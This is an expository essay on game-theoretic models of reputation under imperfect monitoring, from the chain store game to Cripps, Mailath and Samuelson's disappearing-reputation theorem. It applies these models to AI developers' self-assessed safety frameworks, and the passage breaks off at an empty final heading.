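# Imperfect monitoring, deniable breaches and the fading of reputation

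## Background: reputation, noisy signals and AI capability thresholds

A deniable breach is a broken commitment that observers cannot tell apart from honest error, judgment or bad luck. Game theorists study such breaches with models of reputation, which they began building in the early 1980s. Psychologists have run experiments on selfish choices that people can excuse, and researchers in banking and accounting have studied firms that measure their own risk. The problem has also arisen in AI since 2023, as companies that build the most advanced systems have published rules on what they will do when a system becomes dangerously capable. The companies mostly decide for themselves when that point has come.

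In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, an actor's reputation is the probability observers assign to the actor being the kind that always keeps its word. Observers revise this probability after each action they see, and use it to predict what the actor will do next.

### The chain store

The standard example, from the economist Reinhard Selten, is a chain store with shops in many towns and one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, knowing everything that happened in the earlier towns. When a competitor enters, the incumbent can share the market or fight by setting prices so low that both lose money. The payoffs below fit the conditions that Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, set for the game.

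| What happens in one town | Competitor's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, incumbent shares | ½ | 0 |
| Competitor enters, incumbent fights | −½ | −1 |

Selten showed that, by strict logic, the incumbent should share the market with every entrant, even though fighting the first few seems like a good way to scare off the rest. In the last town, there are no later competitors to scare off, so the incumbent shares, and the last competitor foresees this and enters. A fight in the second-to-last town therefore cannot influence the last competitor, so the incumbent shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every competitor enters. Even a long record of fights would change nothing, because everybody knows for certain what the incumbent prefers.

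Kreps and Wilson removed that certainty by having the competitors allow a small chance that the incumbent likes to fight and will do so every time. Later writers call such an actor a commitment type, meaning one that takes the same promised action every time, whatever the incentive. A threat counts as a promise here. The incumbent may instead be a normal type, which keeps a promise only when doing so benefits it over time.

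Competitors who see even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent is the fighting type stay out if more than ten towns remain. A competitor who expects a fight with probability *q* gains ½ − *q* on average by entering, so entry is worthwhile only if a fight is less likely than not. If a competitor enters on that basis and the incumbent fights, the incumbent's reputation more than doubles. This is because the fighting type always fights, so Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) divides the old reputation by the probability of a fight, which was below one half. Ten doublings would raise one in a thousand above 1, which is impossible for a probability. An incumbent who keeps fighting can therefore meet at most ten competitors for whom entry is worth the risk, however many towns there are.

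The normal incumbent has a reason to keep fighting, even though a fight costs 1 today. Sharing would reveal that it is the normal type, since the fighting type never shares, and every later competitor would then enter. When many towns remain, each worth 2 if no competitor enters, the incumbent would fight, and competitors who expect this stay out. The normal type begins to share only near the end of the row of towns.

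Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached the same result in a different way in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, published in the same journal issue. They assumed that fighting always loses the incumbent money in the town where it happens, and that competitors merely suspect the firm might follow a simple rule, either always fight or always share. As those suspicions shrink towards zero, so does the chance that anyone ever sees a fight, but the chance that the threat deters entry does not. A reputation can therefore deter entry for years without being tested. Milgrom and Roberts also pointed to ocean shipping, where government studies early in the twentieth century found established lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. They reasoned that a firm thinking of entering a trade with that history would at least consider that it might be treated the same way.

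All this depends on how much the incumbent cares about later towns. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 giving the weight an actor puts on the next period relative to this one. At 0.9, a dollar of profit next year counts as ninety cents now. With the payoffs in the table, a normal-type incumbent whose discount factor is below one third shares the market with the first competitor who enters. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it and the more weight they put on the future.

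### When observers see everything

The chain store uses its reputation to deter rivals, but the same reasoning applies to promises that benefit other people. The applications in Li and Pei's *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2021) include a government that promises low taxes but is tempted to raise them after citizens have invested, and a central bank tempted to break a promise of low inflation.

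In *Reputation Effects*, Mailath (2007) considers a firm that sells to a new customer each period. Hard work is costly for the firm, and customers buy the expensive version of its product only if they expect hard work. When they buy that version, the firm earns 2 per period if it works hard and 3 if it slacks. It earns 1 if it slacks and they buy the cheap version. Suppose everyone can see past effort, and a single lapse sends customers to the cheap version for good. The firm then gains one unit now from a lapse and loses one unit in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.95, those losses are worth 19 units today, so the firm works hard. At any discount factor below 0.5, they are worth less than the one unit gained, so it slacks.

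In game theory, monitoring is perfect when observers see the action itself. The commitment type never slacks, so a firm's first lapse proves that it is the normal type, and its reputation falls to zero in one step. Kreps and Wilson conceded that reputations break easily in their model, and they thought this was part of the reason reputation is powerful: "The power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility."

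A firm can also build a reputation when customers initially think it very unlikely to be the commitment type. Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016), in *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, use much the same example and call this type an "honorable firm". If customers think the firm is at least as likely to slack as to work hard, and then see it work hard, the probability they give to the honorable type at least doubles. A patient firm therefore needs only a limited run of good periods to win them over. The initial probability must be above zero, however. As Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, if customers were certain that the firm was normal, no number of good periods would by itself give them a reason to expect another.

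Even with perfect monitoring, however, the firm may settle into a pattern in which it works hard often enough to keep customers buying and slacks the rest of the time. Li and Pei derived a formula for the minimum share of periods in which reputation makes a very patient firm work hard. With Mailath's payoffs, the minimum is about one third, counting early periods more heavily than late ones. In other stable patterns, the firm always works hard.

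### When observers see only results

Most promises are harder to check. A driver pays a garage for a repair, and a week later the car breaks down again. The driver sees the breakdown but didn't see the work, and has to guess whether the mechanic skimped or did everything right but a new part was faulty.

Suppose a careful repair holds nine times in ten and a careless one six times in ten. Customers think it equally likely that the mechanic is a commitment type, who is always careful, or a normal type, whom they expect to be careless. By Bayes' rule, one failed repair lowers the mechanic's reputation from 50% to 20%, while one repair that holds would instead raise it to 60%. If customers had watched the mechanic do a careless job, the reputation would have fallen to zero.

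Under imperfect monitoring, observers see only a signal that depends on both the action and chance, never the action itself. In Mailath's example, diners cannot see how hard a restaurant's cook works, so they judge the effort by the meal, which turns out well more often when the cook tries. In Dalkıran and Yüksel's example, a supervisor at a client firm must infer a consultant's effort from a signal that is right more often than wrong.

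Carelessness is less risky under these conditions. In the garage, six in ten careless jobs leave no trace, and when one does fail, the mechanic can blame the part. An honest mechanic also suffers, because one in ten careful jobs fails and drives customers away. This is a false alarm, meaning a bad signal or a punishment that falls on an actor who kept its word. Customers who leave after any failure give the mechanic a strong reason to take care, but they also punish bad luck. If they forgive failures readily, the mechanic loses little by skimping.

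A reputation can still be valuable when signals are noisy. Mailath explains that a sufficiently patient firm can earn almost as much as if it could commit itself to hard work, because customers who keep seeing good results are eventually convinced. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that under such noise nobody can indefinitely keep a reputation for conduct they have no other reason to maintain.

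### Safety frameworks and who judges them

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a document, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A typical framework identifies a route to catastrophe, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The developer tests whether its models are near the threshold. When a model reaches it, the developer must protect the model better against theft and misuse by customers, and must wait if that protection is not ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High,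 which requires safeguards before release, and Critical, which requires them during development. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve documents and for halting development in eight.

In most cases the same company sets the threshold, chooses the test and decides whether the safeguard is good enough. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Developers can also rewrite the rules. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if safeguards fell behind capabilities, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance institute GovAI. In February 2026 the company replaced its earlier versions with a substantially different policy, which Anthropic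 (2026) describes as a "voluntary framework", and by late May it had reached version 3.3. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several arrangements for governing AI, judges the voluntary commitments of the leading AI companies to have the weakest institutional design in its sample, partly because companies revise them unilaterally and partly because a rival that spends less on safety gains an advantage. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but it still lets them define the thresholds and assess their own models against them.

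A developer with a safety framework is in a position like the mechanic's, except that it also writes the inspection report. Regulators, customers and competitors see test results, a published explanation and a decision to release or hold back, but they seldom see how the company weighed the evidence. The problem is harder than in the mechanic's case because a developer may not know whether its model has crossed a threshold, whereas a mechanic knows whether the work was careful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company disclosed this doubt even though it was inconvenient. Another company with a similar doubt might decide that its model falls below the threshold and release it. That could be an honest mistake, or the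 company could be breaking its promise because the promise had become burdensome, and outsiders could read much the same announcement either way. Does the discretion in these frameworks let a developer break a commitment while appearing to have made a judgment call?

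## Why a reputation fades when conduct is seen only through noise

A developer that bends its own safety framework once, in a doubtful case, gives outsiders very little evidence about whether it keeps its promises. Cripps and colleagues studied what happens when an actor has such opportunities repeatedly. They found that a trusted actor can lapse and lose almost no trust, so an actor without a genuine commitment will lapse, and observers will eventually learn from the lapses that it isn't committed. Their theorem covers any actor with a lasting temptation to lapse and an audience that sees only noisy results. They explain it with a simple game, which later writers present as a story about a firm and its customers.

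### The game and its assumptions

The firm is the one in Mailath's example, which works hard or slacks while each new customer buys the expensive or the cheap version of its product. With the remaining payoffs filled in, the game looks like this:

| | Customer buys the expensive version | Customer buys the cheap version |
|---|---|---|
| Firm works hard | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
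| Firm slacks | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

Slacking earns the firm one unit more than hard work, whatever the customer buys. The customer does better with the expensive version only if hard work is more likely than not. If the firm and a customer dealt just once, the firm would slack, the customer would buy the cheap version and each would get 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Both sides would prefer hard work and the expensive version, so the firm would like customers to believe that it always works hard.

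Customers judge the firm's effort by a noisy signal, such as the quality of a meal. The meal is good with probability *p* (say 0.9) if the firm works hard and with a lower probability *q* (say 0.2) if it slacks. Each customer knows all the earlier signals and assigns some probability to the firm being a commitment type that always works hard.

Noise lowers what a firm can earn even when customers know it is normal. Such a firm works hard only if bad signals cost it future business. Slacking gains it 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.8, so each bad signal must cost it at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43. A firm that works hard still gets a bad signal one time in ten, which costs it about 0.14 per period on average. The most it can earn is therefore about 1.86 per period, compared with 2 if customers saw its effort. Cripps and colleagues give the general formula as 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p*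 − *q*), where *p* is the chance of a good signal when the firm works hard and *q* is the chance when it slacks.

The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Every signal is possible after every action, so no bad meal ever proves that the cook slacked.
- Customers could work out any fixed conduct from the long-run frequency of the signals. With two actions and two signals, this only requires *p* and *q* to differ.
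- The promised action is one the firm has no immediate reason to take. Customers have a single best reply to it, and given that reply the firm would rather do something else.

Hard work meets the last condition, because customers who expect it buy the expensive version, and the firm then earns 3 by slacking and only 2 by working. Working hard with probability exactly one half does not meet it, because customers who expect that are indifferent between the two versions. Cripps and colleagues describe equilibria in which a sufficiently patient normal firm works hard with that probability in every period, so it can keep a reputation for doing so forever.

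Under these assumptions, a normal firm's reputation falls towards zero with probability one. This holds in every Nash equilibrium and at every discount factor below 1, so no arrangement of rewards and punishments can keep customers unsure indefinitely whether the firm is normal. It also holds when customers think the firm might be any of several commitment types.

### Why the two types cannot look alike for ever

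A simplified version of the proof assumes that everyone's behaviour depends only on the firm's current reputation. If the normal firm were certain to work hard at some level of reputation, both types would behave identically there. Customers would then learn nothing about the firm's type from that period's meal, and its reputation would be the same after a bad meal as after a good one. Since future business wouldn't depend on the meal, the firm would gain by slacking, which contradicts the assumption that it works hard. So the normal firm must slack with some probability in every period, and each signal gives customers a little information about its type.

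The full proof covers equilibria in which behaviour depends on the whole history, and it begins with the customers' beliefs. Customers cannot expect their own opinion of the firm to rise or fall, because if they did they would revise it at once. The reputation is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. A martingale that always stays between 0 and 1 must settle down in the long run.

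A reputation can settle above zero only if customers come to expect the same conduct from both types. As long as they expect a normal firm to behave differently from the commitment type, a good meal is more likely from one than from the other, so each meal changes the reputation. Cripps and colleagues prove that the product of three numbers shrinks to zero: the reputation, one minus the reputation, and the gap between the promised conduct and the conduct customers expect from a normal firm. If the firm is normal, the reputation cannot approach 1, because customers who follow Bayes' rule do not become certain of something false, so either the reputation or the gap must shrink to zero.

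Suppose the gap disappears but the reputation does not. Customers now expect hard work from either type, so they buy the expensive version, and one more bad meal hardly changes what they expect. The firm knows this because it sees everything the customers see. Imagine it is sure that customers will buy the expensive version for the next 100 periods, whatever happens tonight. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything it could lose after that is worth at most about a third of a unit today, while slacking tonight earns it a full unit.

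A normal firm in this position slacks. Customers understand its incentives, so they cannot keep expecting it to work hard, and the two types therefore do not look alike. The only remaining possibility is that the reputation goes to zero.

The discount factor matters because a firm that gave the distant future the same weight as the present might refuse to slack even once. A tiny change in beliefs could still cost it a great deal over an endless future.

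The argument also depends on the noise. When customers can see effort directly, a patient normal firm can keep working hard forever for fear that one lapse would expose it, and customers may never learn whether it does so by nature or by calculation. But a looser promise can make the reputation fade even when customers see everything. Cripps and colleagues consider a commitment type that works hard three times in four, at random. A lapse that customers witness is then consistent with the promise, so it works like a noisy signal and the theorem applies again. A rule that allows exceptions at the actor's discretion could have a similar effect, because observers may see an exception clearly without knowing whether it was legitimate.

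### What one bad signal costs

A numerical example shows how slowly the evidence can build up. Suppose a normal firm cuts corners at random in one period out of ten, and customers know that normal firms do this. The example illustrates how beliefs change. It is not an equilibrium, because customers who expect hard work at least nine times in ten would buy the expensive version from either type, so the firm would have no reason to stop at one lapse in ten.

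The commitment type produces a good signal with probability 0.9, and the normal type does so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. A bad signal therefore has probability 0.10 under the commitment type and 0.17 under the normal type. By Bayes' rule, a bad signal multiplies the odds that the firm is the commitment type by 0.10/0.17, or about 0.59, and a good signal multiplies them by 0.90/0.83, or about 1.08.

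If the firm's reputation is 0.50, one bad signal lowers it to 0.37. If its reputation is 0.99, the same signal lowers it only to 0.983, because the odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 58 to 1. Customers who trust the firm this much attribute the bad meal to luck, and it would take nine bad meals in a row to bring its reputation below one half. The firm therefore risks losing less trust by cutting corners once when its reputation is 0.99 than when it is 0.50.

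Over many periods, though, the lapses leave a trace. It is easiest to follow on a logarithmic scale, where each signal adds to or subtracts from the evidence. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, use this approach for a chain store whose competitors receive noisy public news about its type. When the actor is normal, the logarithm of the odds drifts downwards. The average drop per signal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how well signals separate two hypotheses. In the firm's case the average change is

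0.83 × ln(0.90/0.83) + 0.17 × ln(0.10/0.17) ≈ −0.023.

For the odds to go from 99 to 1 in favour of commitment to 99 to 1 against, their logarithm must fall by 2 × ln 99, or 9.19. Dividing by 0.023 gives about 400 periods. The true average is slightly higher, because the last bad signal usually carries the odds a little past the mark. The same calculation for other rates of cutting corners gives these results:

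| How often the normal firm cuts corners | Share of good signals | Average periods until the odds go from 99:1 to 1:99 | Lapses in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period in 100 | 89.3% | about 34,500 | about 345 |
| 1 period in 20 | 86.5% | about 1,500 | about 75 |
| 1 period in 10 | 83% | a little over 400 | about 40 |
| Every period | 20% | between 7 and 8 | between 7 and 8 |

Halving the rate of lapses from one in ten to one in twenty makes detection take almost four times as long, so the firm that lapses less often commits more lapses in total before it is detected. These conditions also favour the customers, who receive a new signal every period and know exactly how informative it is. Suppose outsiders learned as much from each of an AI developer's decisions about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold as these customers learn from each signal. If the developer made four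 such decisions a year and cheated on one in ten, outsiders would need about a century to detect the cheating.

The reputation of a commitment-type firm tends to grow instead. A bad signal hurts it just as much as it hurts a normal firm, but the logarithm of its odds rises by about 0.02 per period on average. If its odds start at 99 to 1, the chance that bad luck will ever take them down to 1 to 99 is below one in 9,800. In the theorem, then, a reputation fades because observers are learning that the firm is normal, which benefits customers and poses little long-run risk to a firm that always keeps its word.

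### Why a patient firm can still profit from a reputation

The theorem seems to clash with *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992), which proved that a patient firm can earn almost the full value of a commitment under noisy signals. As the discount factor approaches 1, the firm's average earnings in every Nash equilibrium are at least close to 2, which is more than the 1.86 available to a firm that customers know to be normal.

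A normal firm can get this much by copying the commitment type until customers come to expect hard work. As Mailath explains, the limit on how many periods this takes depends on the noise and the initial reputation, but not on the firm's patience. Suppose it takes 50 periods, during which the firm earns nothing, and the firm then earns 2 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.95, the early periods count so much that the firm's average is only 0.15. At 0.999, the average is 1.90.

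The two theorems are compatible because they fix patience and reputation in a different order. Fudenberg and Levine start with a given reputation and then make the firm patient enough for the guarantee to apply, which takes more patience when the reputation is lower. Cripps and colleagues start with a given level of patience and let time pass until the normal firm's reputation is too low for the guarantee to apply at that level. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025), a study of how voters replace politicians, describes the earlier bounds as holding "ex ante", meaning as seen from the start of the relationship.

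Most of a firm's average earnings come from early periods. Wolitzky (2024), in the lecture notes *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, puts the number of periods that matter at roughly 1/(1 − discount factor). At a discount factor of 0.99, this is 100 periods, which carry 63% of the total weight. Everything after period 1,000 carries less than one part in 20,000. The firm can therefore collect almost the full value of a commitment and still lose its reputation later, when the loss hardly matters to the firm but does matter to its customers at that time.

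The firm could keep its reputation by working hard in every period, which would earn it close to 2. Mailath points out that it can do better by slacking now and then, since it earns 3 each time it does so while customers are still buying the expensive version. Wolitzky adds that these lapses may be rare but never stop, and that they eventually erode its reputation. The firm loses its reputation by using it profitably, without miscalculating.

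Patience does not always make a reputation worth building. In Dilmé and Kolb's version of the chain store game, competitors see every fight, as in the original, but also receive a noisy public signal each period about whether the incumbent is tough or normal. Having more towns makes deterrence more valuable, but the signals gradually erode a normal incumbent's reputation. Which effect is stronger depends on the cost of a fight. Above a certain cost, the incumbent cannot rely on deterring every competitor in the early towns, however many towns there are and even if it is almost perfectly patient.

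Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee also requires customers to understand how the signals arise. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, relaxed this requirement in the firm-and-customer game. Suppose customers believe that a committed firm would serve good meals 91% of the time, when no firm can do better than 90%. They then attribute even a long record of good meals to a normal firm, because they think a committed one would have done slightly better. Vong proved that a patient normal firm can then earn no more than 1.86, so the gain from reputation disappears. This happens however small the customers' mistake is. Vong gives the example of a central bank that keeps inflation low but gets no credit for discipline, because the public thinks economic conditions were favourable.

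### When the firm cannot see what observers think

In the 2004 proof, everything that customers know is public, so the firm knows its own reputation and can work out when another bad signal would make almost no difference. Real observers often have private information. For example, a company that learns about others from market prices may draw different conclusions depending on how much it produced itself, which the others may not know.

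*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004; final journal version 2007) extended the theorem to such private beliefs. It also replaced the stream of one-time customers with a single observer who stays in the relationship and thinks ahead.

Private beliefs make the proof harder because the firm might keep working hard for fear of lapsing when the observer is less convinced than it supposes. Cripps and colleagues show that this uncertainty cannot protect the reputation for ever. If the observer's private experience has convinced him that the firm is committed, he acts on that belief period after period. His actions affect the signals that both sides see, so the firm eventually becomes almost sure of what he believes. It then knows that a lapse would do it little harm, and the original argument applies.

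The extension also partly settles when reputations fade. The 2004 theorem left open the possibility that for any date, however distant, a normal firm's reputation survived beyond it in some equilibrium. Cripps and colleagues ruled this out by proving that each game has a date after which, in every equilibrium, a normal firm's reputation is almost certainly close to zero and stays there. They proved the same for games that end, provided they last long enough.

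Neither paper gives a formula for the date, which can vary with the noise, the initial reputation and the firm's patience. In the example of the firm that cuts corners one time in a hundred, customers needed more than 30,000 periods to reverse their opinion. A real company might be sold, go bankrupt or leave the business long before that. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that observers will catch a particular actor in time to act.

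### When signals carry little information

Reputations fade because signals carry information about conduct. If *p* and *q* were both 0.9, meals would be equally likely to be good whether or not the cook made an effort. Customers would learn nothing from them, and a firm with an initial reputation of 0.6 would keep it forever. Customers would go on buying the expensive version because hard work would still seem more likely than not. The firm's reputation would give it no reason to behave well, and a normal firm would slack in every period because nobody would ever find out.

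Signals can also distinguish some kinds of conduct but not others. Suppose the cook can also make a middling effort, which produces a good meal 55% of the time. A cook who always makes a middling effort has the same long-run record as one who works hard on a random half of the evenings and slacks on the rest. Customers who learn only whether each meal was good or bad cannot tell the two apart, however many meals they count. Cripps and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that different mixtures of actions always produce different signal frequencies. With only two possible signals, this requirement can hold for two actions but not for three.

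Observers may also be unable to see the circumstances that determine what a signal means. Vong describes a model by the economists Deb and Ishii in which the same signal can indicate good conduct in one state of the world and bad conduct in another. Observers may then predict the signals correctly and still have no reason to reward them, which weakens the incentive to build a reputation.

Outsiders who watch AI developers can have this problem, because a release without stronger safeguards looks the same whether the model is harmless or dangerous. Unless later events or independent tests reveal how dangerous the model was, outsiders could see many such releases and learn little about which kind of company the developer is. The theorem's prediction that observers eventually learn the truth would then fail, and the pressure on the developer to keep its word would disappear.

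### Conduct after the reputation has gone

A firm may keep working hard after customers have learned that it is normal. Cripps and colleagues proved that behaviour comes to resemble an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the firm's type, and that game has many equilibria. In one of them, the firm slacks in every period and customers buy the cheap version. They showed that, under an additional technical condition, a relationship can end this way with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, even if the firm is so patient that it starts by working hard for a long time.

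In other equilibria, customers know the firm is normal but still give it a reason to work at least part of the time by buying the expensive version less often after bad signals. A patient firm can earn up to 1.86 in this way. The normal firm has lost only the extra income that came from customers' doubt about its type. If it had another motive to work hard from the start, such as a cook's pride in the food that outweighed the effort, the promised action would be in its immediate interest and the theorem would not apply.

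Wolitzky calls the result "a bit surprising", because reputations seem to matter in relationships that have lasted a long time. One explanation is that customers keep a firm honest by punishing bad results. Another is that customers repeatedly become uncertain again about the firm's type, for example after a change of management that might have replaced a normal type with a committed one.

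## How good conduct can survive noisy observation

A reputation fades because observers who collect enough noisy signals eventually learn what kind of actor they are dealing with. Good conduct can last if something keeps observers unsure, such as short memories or a change of management they can't see. It can also last when observers know exactly what the actor wants, as long as they punish bad results regardless of who was to blame. But conduct often comes and goes when observers stay unsure, and punishing bad results this way also punishes honest actors who were unlucky.

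### Firms that may have changed

A regular who gets a bad meal at a good restaurant may wonder whether the chef has left. Mailath and Samuelson built a model on this suspicion in 2001 and describe it in their later survey. A competent firm can work hard or slack, while an inept one always slacks. After each period, a new firm may, with small probability, take over under the same name, and customers cannot see whether this has happened. Customers pay more when they are more confident that the firm is competent, so a competent firm has a reason to show that it isn't inept.

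Suppose meals turn out well nine times in ten with hard work and two times in ten without it. Each period, there is a 5% chance that the firm is taken over, and the new owner is as likely to be competent as inept. If competent firms always work hard, customers' confidence that the firm is competent levels off at about 97%, no matter how many good meals they have had, because the firm may have changed hands recently. One bad meal then cuts their confidence to about 78%. Without takeovers, confidence could climb to 99.99%, and a bad meal would lower it only to 99.92%.

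Mailath and Samuelson proved that a competent firm can keep working hard forever if effort costs it little enough and customers always think an incompetent owner might take it over. Without possible takeovers, and if customers act only on their current confidence in the firm, they eventually become almost certain that it is competent, and it loses its incentive to work. A firm can therefore benefit when customers constantly fear that it might become incompetent.

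Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson applied the same idea to commitment types in 2012. In their model, which Mailath and Samuelson also summarise, a new owner may be one who always works hard, so a firm's reputation never falls to zero. If firms change hands one period in 20 and one new owner in ten is a commitment type, the reputation stays at or above 0.5% however bad the firm's record. A normal firm can rebuild from there if it is patient enough to find rebuilding worthwhile. Ekmekci and colleagues proved that, if takeovers are also rare, such a firm can expect nearly the full value of a commitment from any point in its history. That value is 2 per period in the firm-and-customer game.

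But a high payoff for the firm doesn't guarantee steady good conduct. Mailath and Samuelson adapt a model by Christopher Phelan in which customers see effort directly but don't see takeovers. Suppose again that the chance of a takeover is 5%, and that half of new owners always work hard. A firm that has just slacked has a reputation of 2.5%. Four periods of hard work raise it to 7%, 16%, 33% and finally 66%. Until it reaches 66%, a normal firm slacks at random, just often enough that customers always put the chance of hard work at one half. At 66% it slacks for certain, and its reputation falls back to 2.5%.

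All these models depend on customers not noticing the takeover. If customers noticed, they would start afresh with the new owner and gradually learn that owner's type, as in the 2004 theorem. A new chief executive at a leading AI company would be widely reported, so the models fit that kind of change badly. They are better suited to changes that outsiders cannot see, such as a safety team losing influence over releases or a cash shortage making delay harder to afford.

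Such changes could also happen faster than evidence accumulates. In the earlier example, observers needed about 400 signals to reverse their opinion of a firm that cut corners one period in ten. An AI company that made four threshold decisions a year and changed character every ten years would produce only about 40 signals between changes. Outsiders would stay unsure about its current character, but they would also learn too little from a single decision to justify a strong reaction.

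Sometimes the observers choose when to replace the actor. Kartik and colleagues study voters who see how well politicians perform and can replace them. They compare this to company boards overseeing chief executives. Some politicians always make an effort, while opportunists do so only if it helps them stay in office. When effort is not very burdensome, performance reflects it clearly and politicians are patient, the threat of dismissal can make even opportunists work in every period. The same conditions also allow equilibria in which opportunists keep returning to office and slacking. In those equilibria, voters sometimes dismiss a politician with a good record because they correctly expect an opportunist with that record to exploit it.

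Paradoxically, voters are safer in the long run when the threat of dismissal is too weak to keep opportunistic politicians working all the time. Kartik and colleagues proved that every opportunist then eventually loses office, and voters find a good politician whom they keep forever. Customers and regulators can't vote out an AI developer's management. Its board may be able to, but the mechanism works only if the board wants the safety commitments kept.

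The type of news customers receive also affects when a firm invests in quality. Mailath and Samuelson describe work by Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn on a firm whose customers learn about quality only from occasional events. If the events are breakthroughs that only a good product can produce, the firm may invest while its reputation is poor and stop once it is good. If they are breakdowns that only a bad product can have, the firm may invest to protect a good reputation and stop after losing it. Successful AI safeguards rarely make news, so an AI developer is probably closer to the second case, and its incentive to take care could be weakest after a public failure.

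### Short memories and edited records

Observers who forget can also remain uncertain forever. In a simple model by the economist Qingmin Liu, each customer sees only what the firm did in the previous period. Mailath and Samuelson apply this model to their game, assuming that customers initially think the firm is at least as likely to be committed as normal. A normal firm with a clean record slacks, since the customer will buy the expensive version anyway. After a lapse, it works hard with probability one half each period until its record is clean, and then it slacks again.

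At a discount factor of 0.9, customers who see a lapse still buy the expensive version 44% of the time. A normal firm that starts with a clean record earns an average of 2 per period, as much as if it always worked hard for customers who trusted it. Customers know that normal firms behave this way, but they cannot tell whether a firm with a clean record is normal.

Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz examined longer records in a 2014 study. In the equilibria they examine, a normal firm with a clean visible record supplies the lowest quality, which uses up its reputation. It then chooses at random each period between the lowest quality and the commitment type's quality, until a run of good periods makes the whole visible record clean again. If the record is long enough, a very patient firm can expect close to the full value of a commitment at every point in the cycle.

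Such cycles are not inevitable. In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023), customers see how often a seller slacked in its last few periods but not in which ones, much as eBay shows totals of good and bad ratings for the past six months. Hard work also costs the seller less when customers trust the seller. Pei proved that, under these conditions, the seller never benefits from losing a clean record by slacking and later restoring it. A patient seller can also gain from a reputation even if the record covers only one period.

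A long record can serve customers worse than a short one. Suppose the record covers 20 periods and customers expect a normal seller to slack once in every 20. A customer who sees one lapse knows the seller isn't a commitment type, but puts the chance of a lapse today at only about one in 20 and buys anyway. The seller can then slack once every 20 periods without losing business. When the record is short, a single lapse makes up much of it and customers react, so a patient seller works hard in almost every period. Pei proved that customers can count on this effort only if the record is shorter than some cutoff.

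Researchers keep old versions of AI developers' safety frameworks and compare them with new ones, so a developer cannot simply wait for people to forget a lapse. But a long record could also protect a developer that rarely lapses, because one doubtful decision among 20 sound ones gives customers little reason to leave.

Observers may also stay uncertain because they use too simple a model of the actor. Mailath and Samuelson describe customers who keep a running tally of good and bad conduct and assume that each type of firm behaves well in some fixed share of periods. A patient normal firm behaves well just often enough to keep the tally above the level where customers would stop buying the expensive version. The customers never discover its type because they never consider that it might base its conduct on the tally.

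A third party can help sustain good conduct by deliberately withholding information. In another model that Mailath and Samuelson discuss, a ratings agency sees every signal about a firm but shows customers only its latest rating. A high rating is a recommendation to buy the expensive version, and a low one means that the firm is serving a punishment. In one equilibrium, the firm works hard whenever it isn't serving a punishment, and punishments are rare. Customers never learn enough from the ratings to work out whether the firm is committed.

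This works because the firm cannot change its rating. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2023) examines what happens when it can. In the model, an honest firm always supplies high quality and never deletes entries from its record, while an opportunist can delete a bad entry for less than high quality would cost. Online sellers do something similar when they use payments or threats to get customers to remove reviews. Since customers cannot tell how many entries have been deleted, a firm can prove its honesty only by having a long clean record. An honest firm that expects a long life will usually have a long record, so customers are suspicious of a short one even when the firm is honest.

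Opportunists still have a reason to build a record, but winning full trust takes so long that the reputation is worth almost nothing to them at the start. Pei proved that when firms live long enough, even a small share of opportunists eliminates the returns from building a reputation. An AI developer cannot make the public forget a release, but it can choose which test results and internal disagreements to publish, so a published record with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks.

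Most of these models include a type of firm that is never tempted to cheat, which is hard to believe of any real company. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, leaves this type out. Every seller in the model gains by cheating a buyer who trusts it, and sellers differ only in how much good work costs them. Pei found that all but the lowest-cost seller can still benefit from buyers' uncertainty. In the equilibria best for sellers, they exploit trust and win it back while buyers slowly learn about their costs, until the learning stops. If buyers lose as much from bad work as they gain from good work, sellers with intermediate costs do good work about half the time that buyers trust them. A reputation can survive without an incorruptible type, but the conduct it supports may be barely good enough to keep buyers.

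### Punishing bad luck

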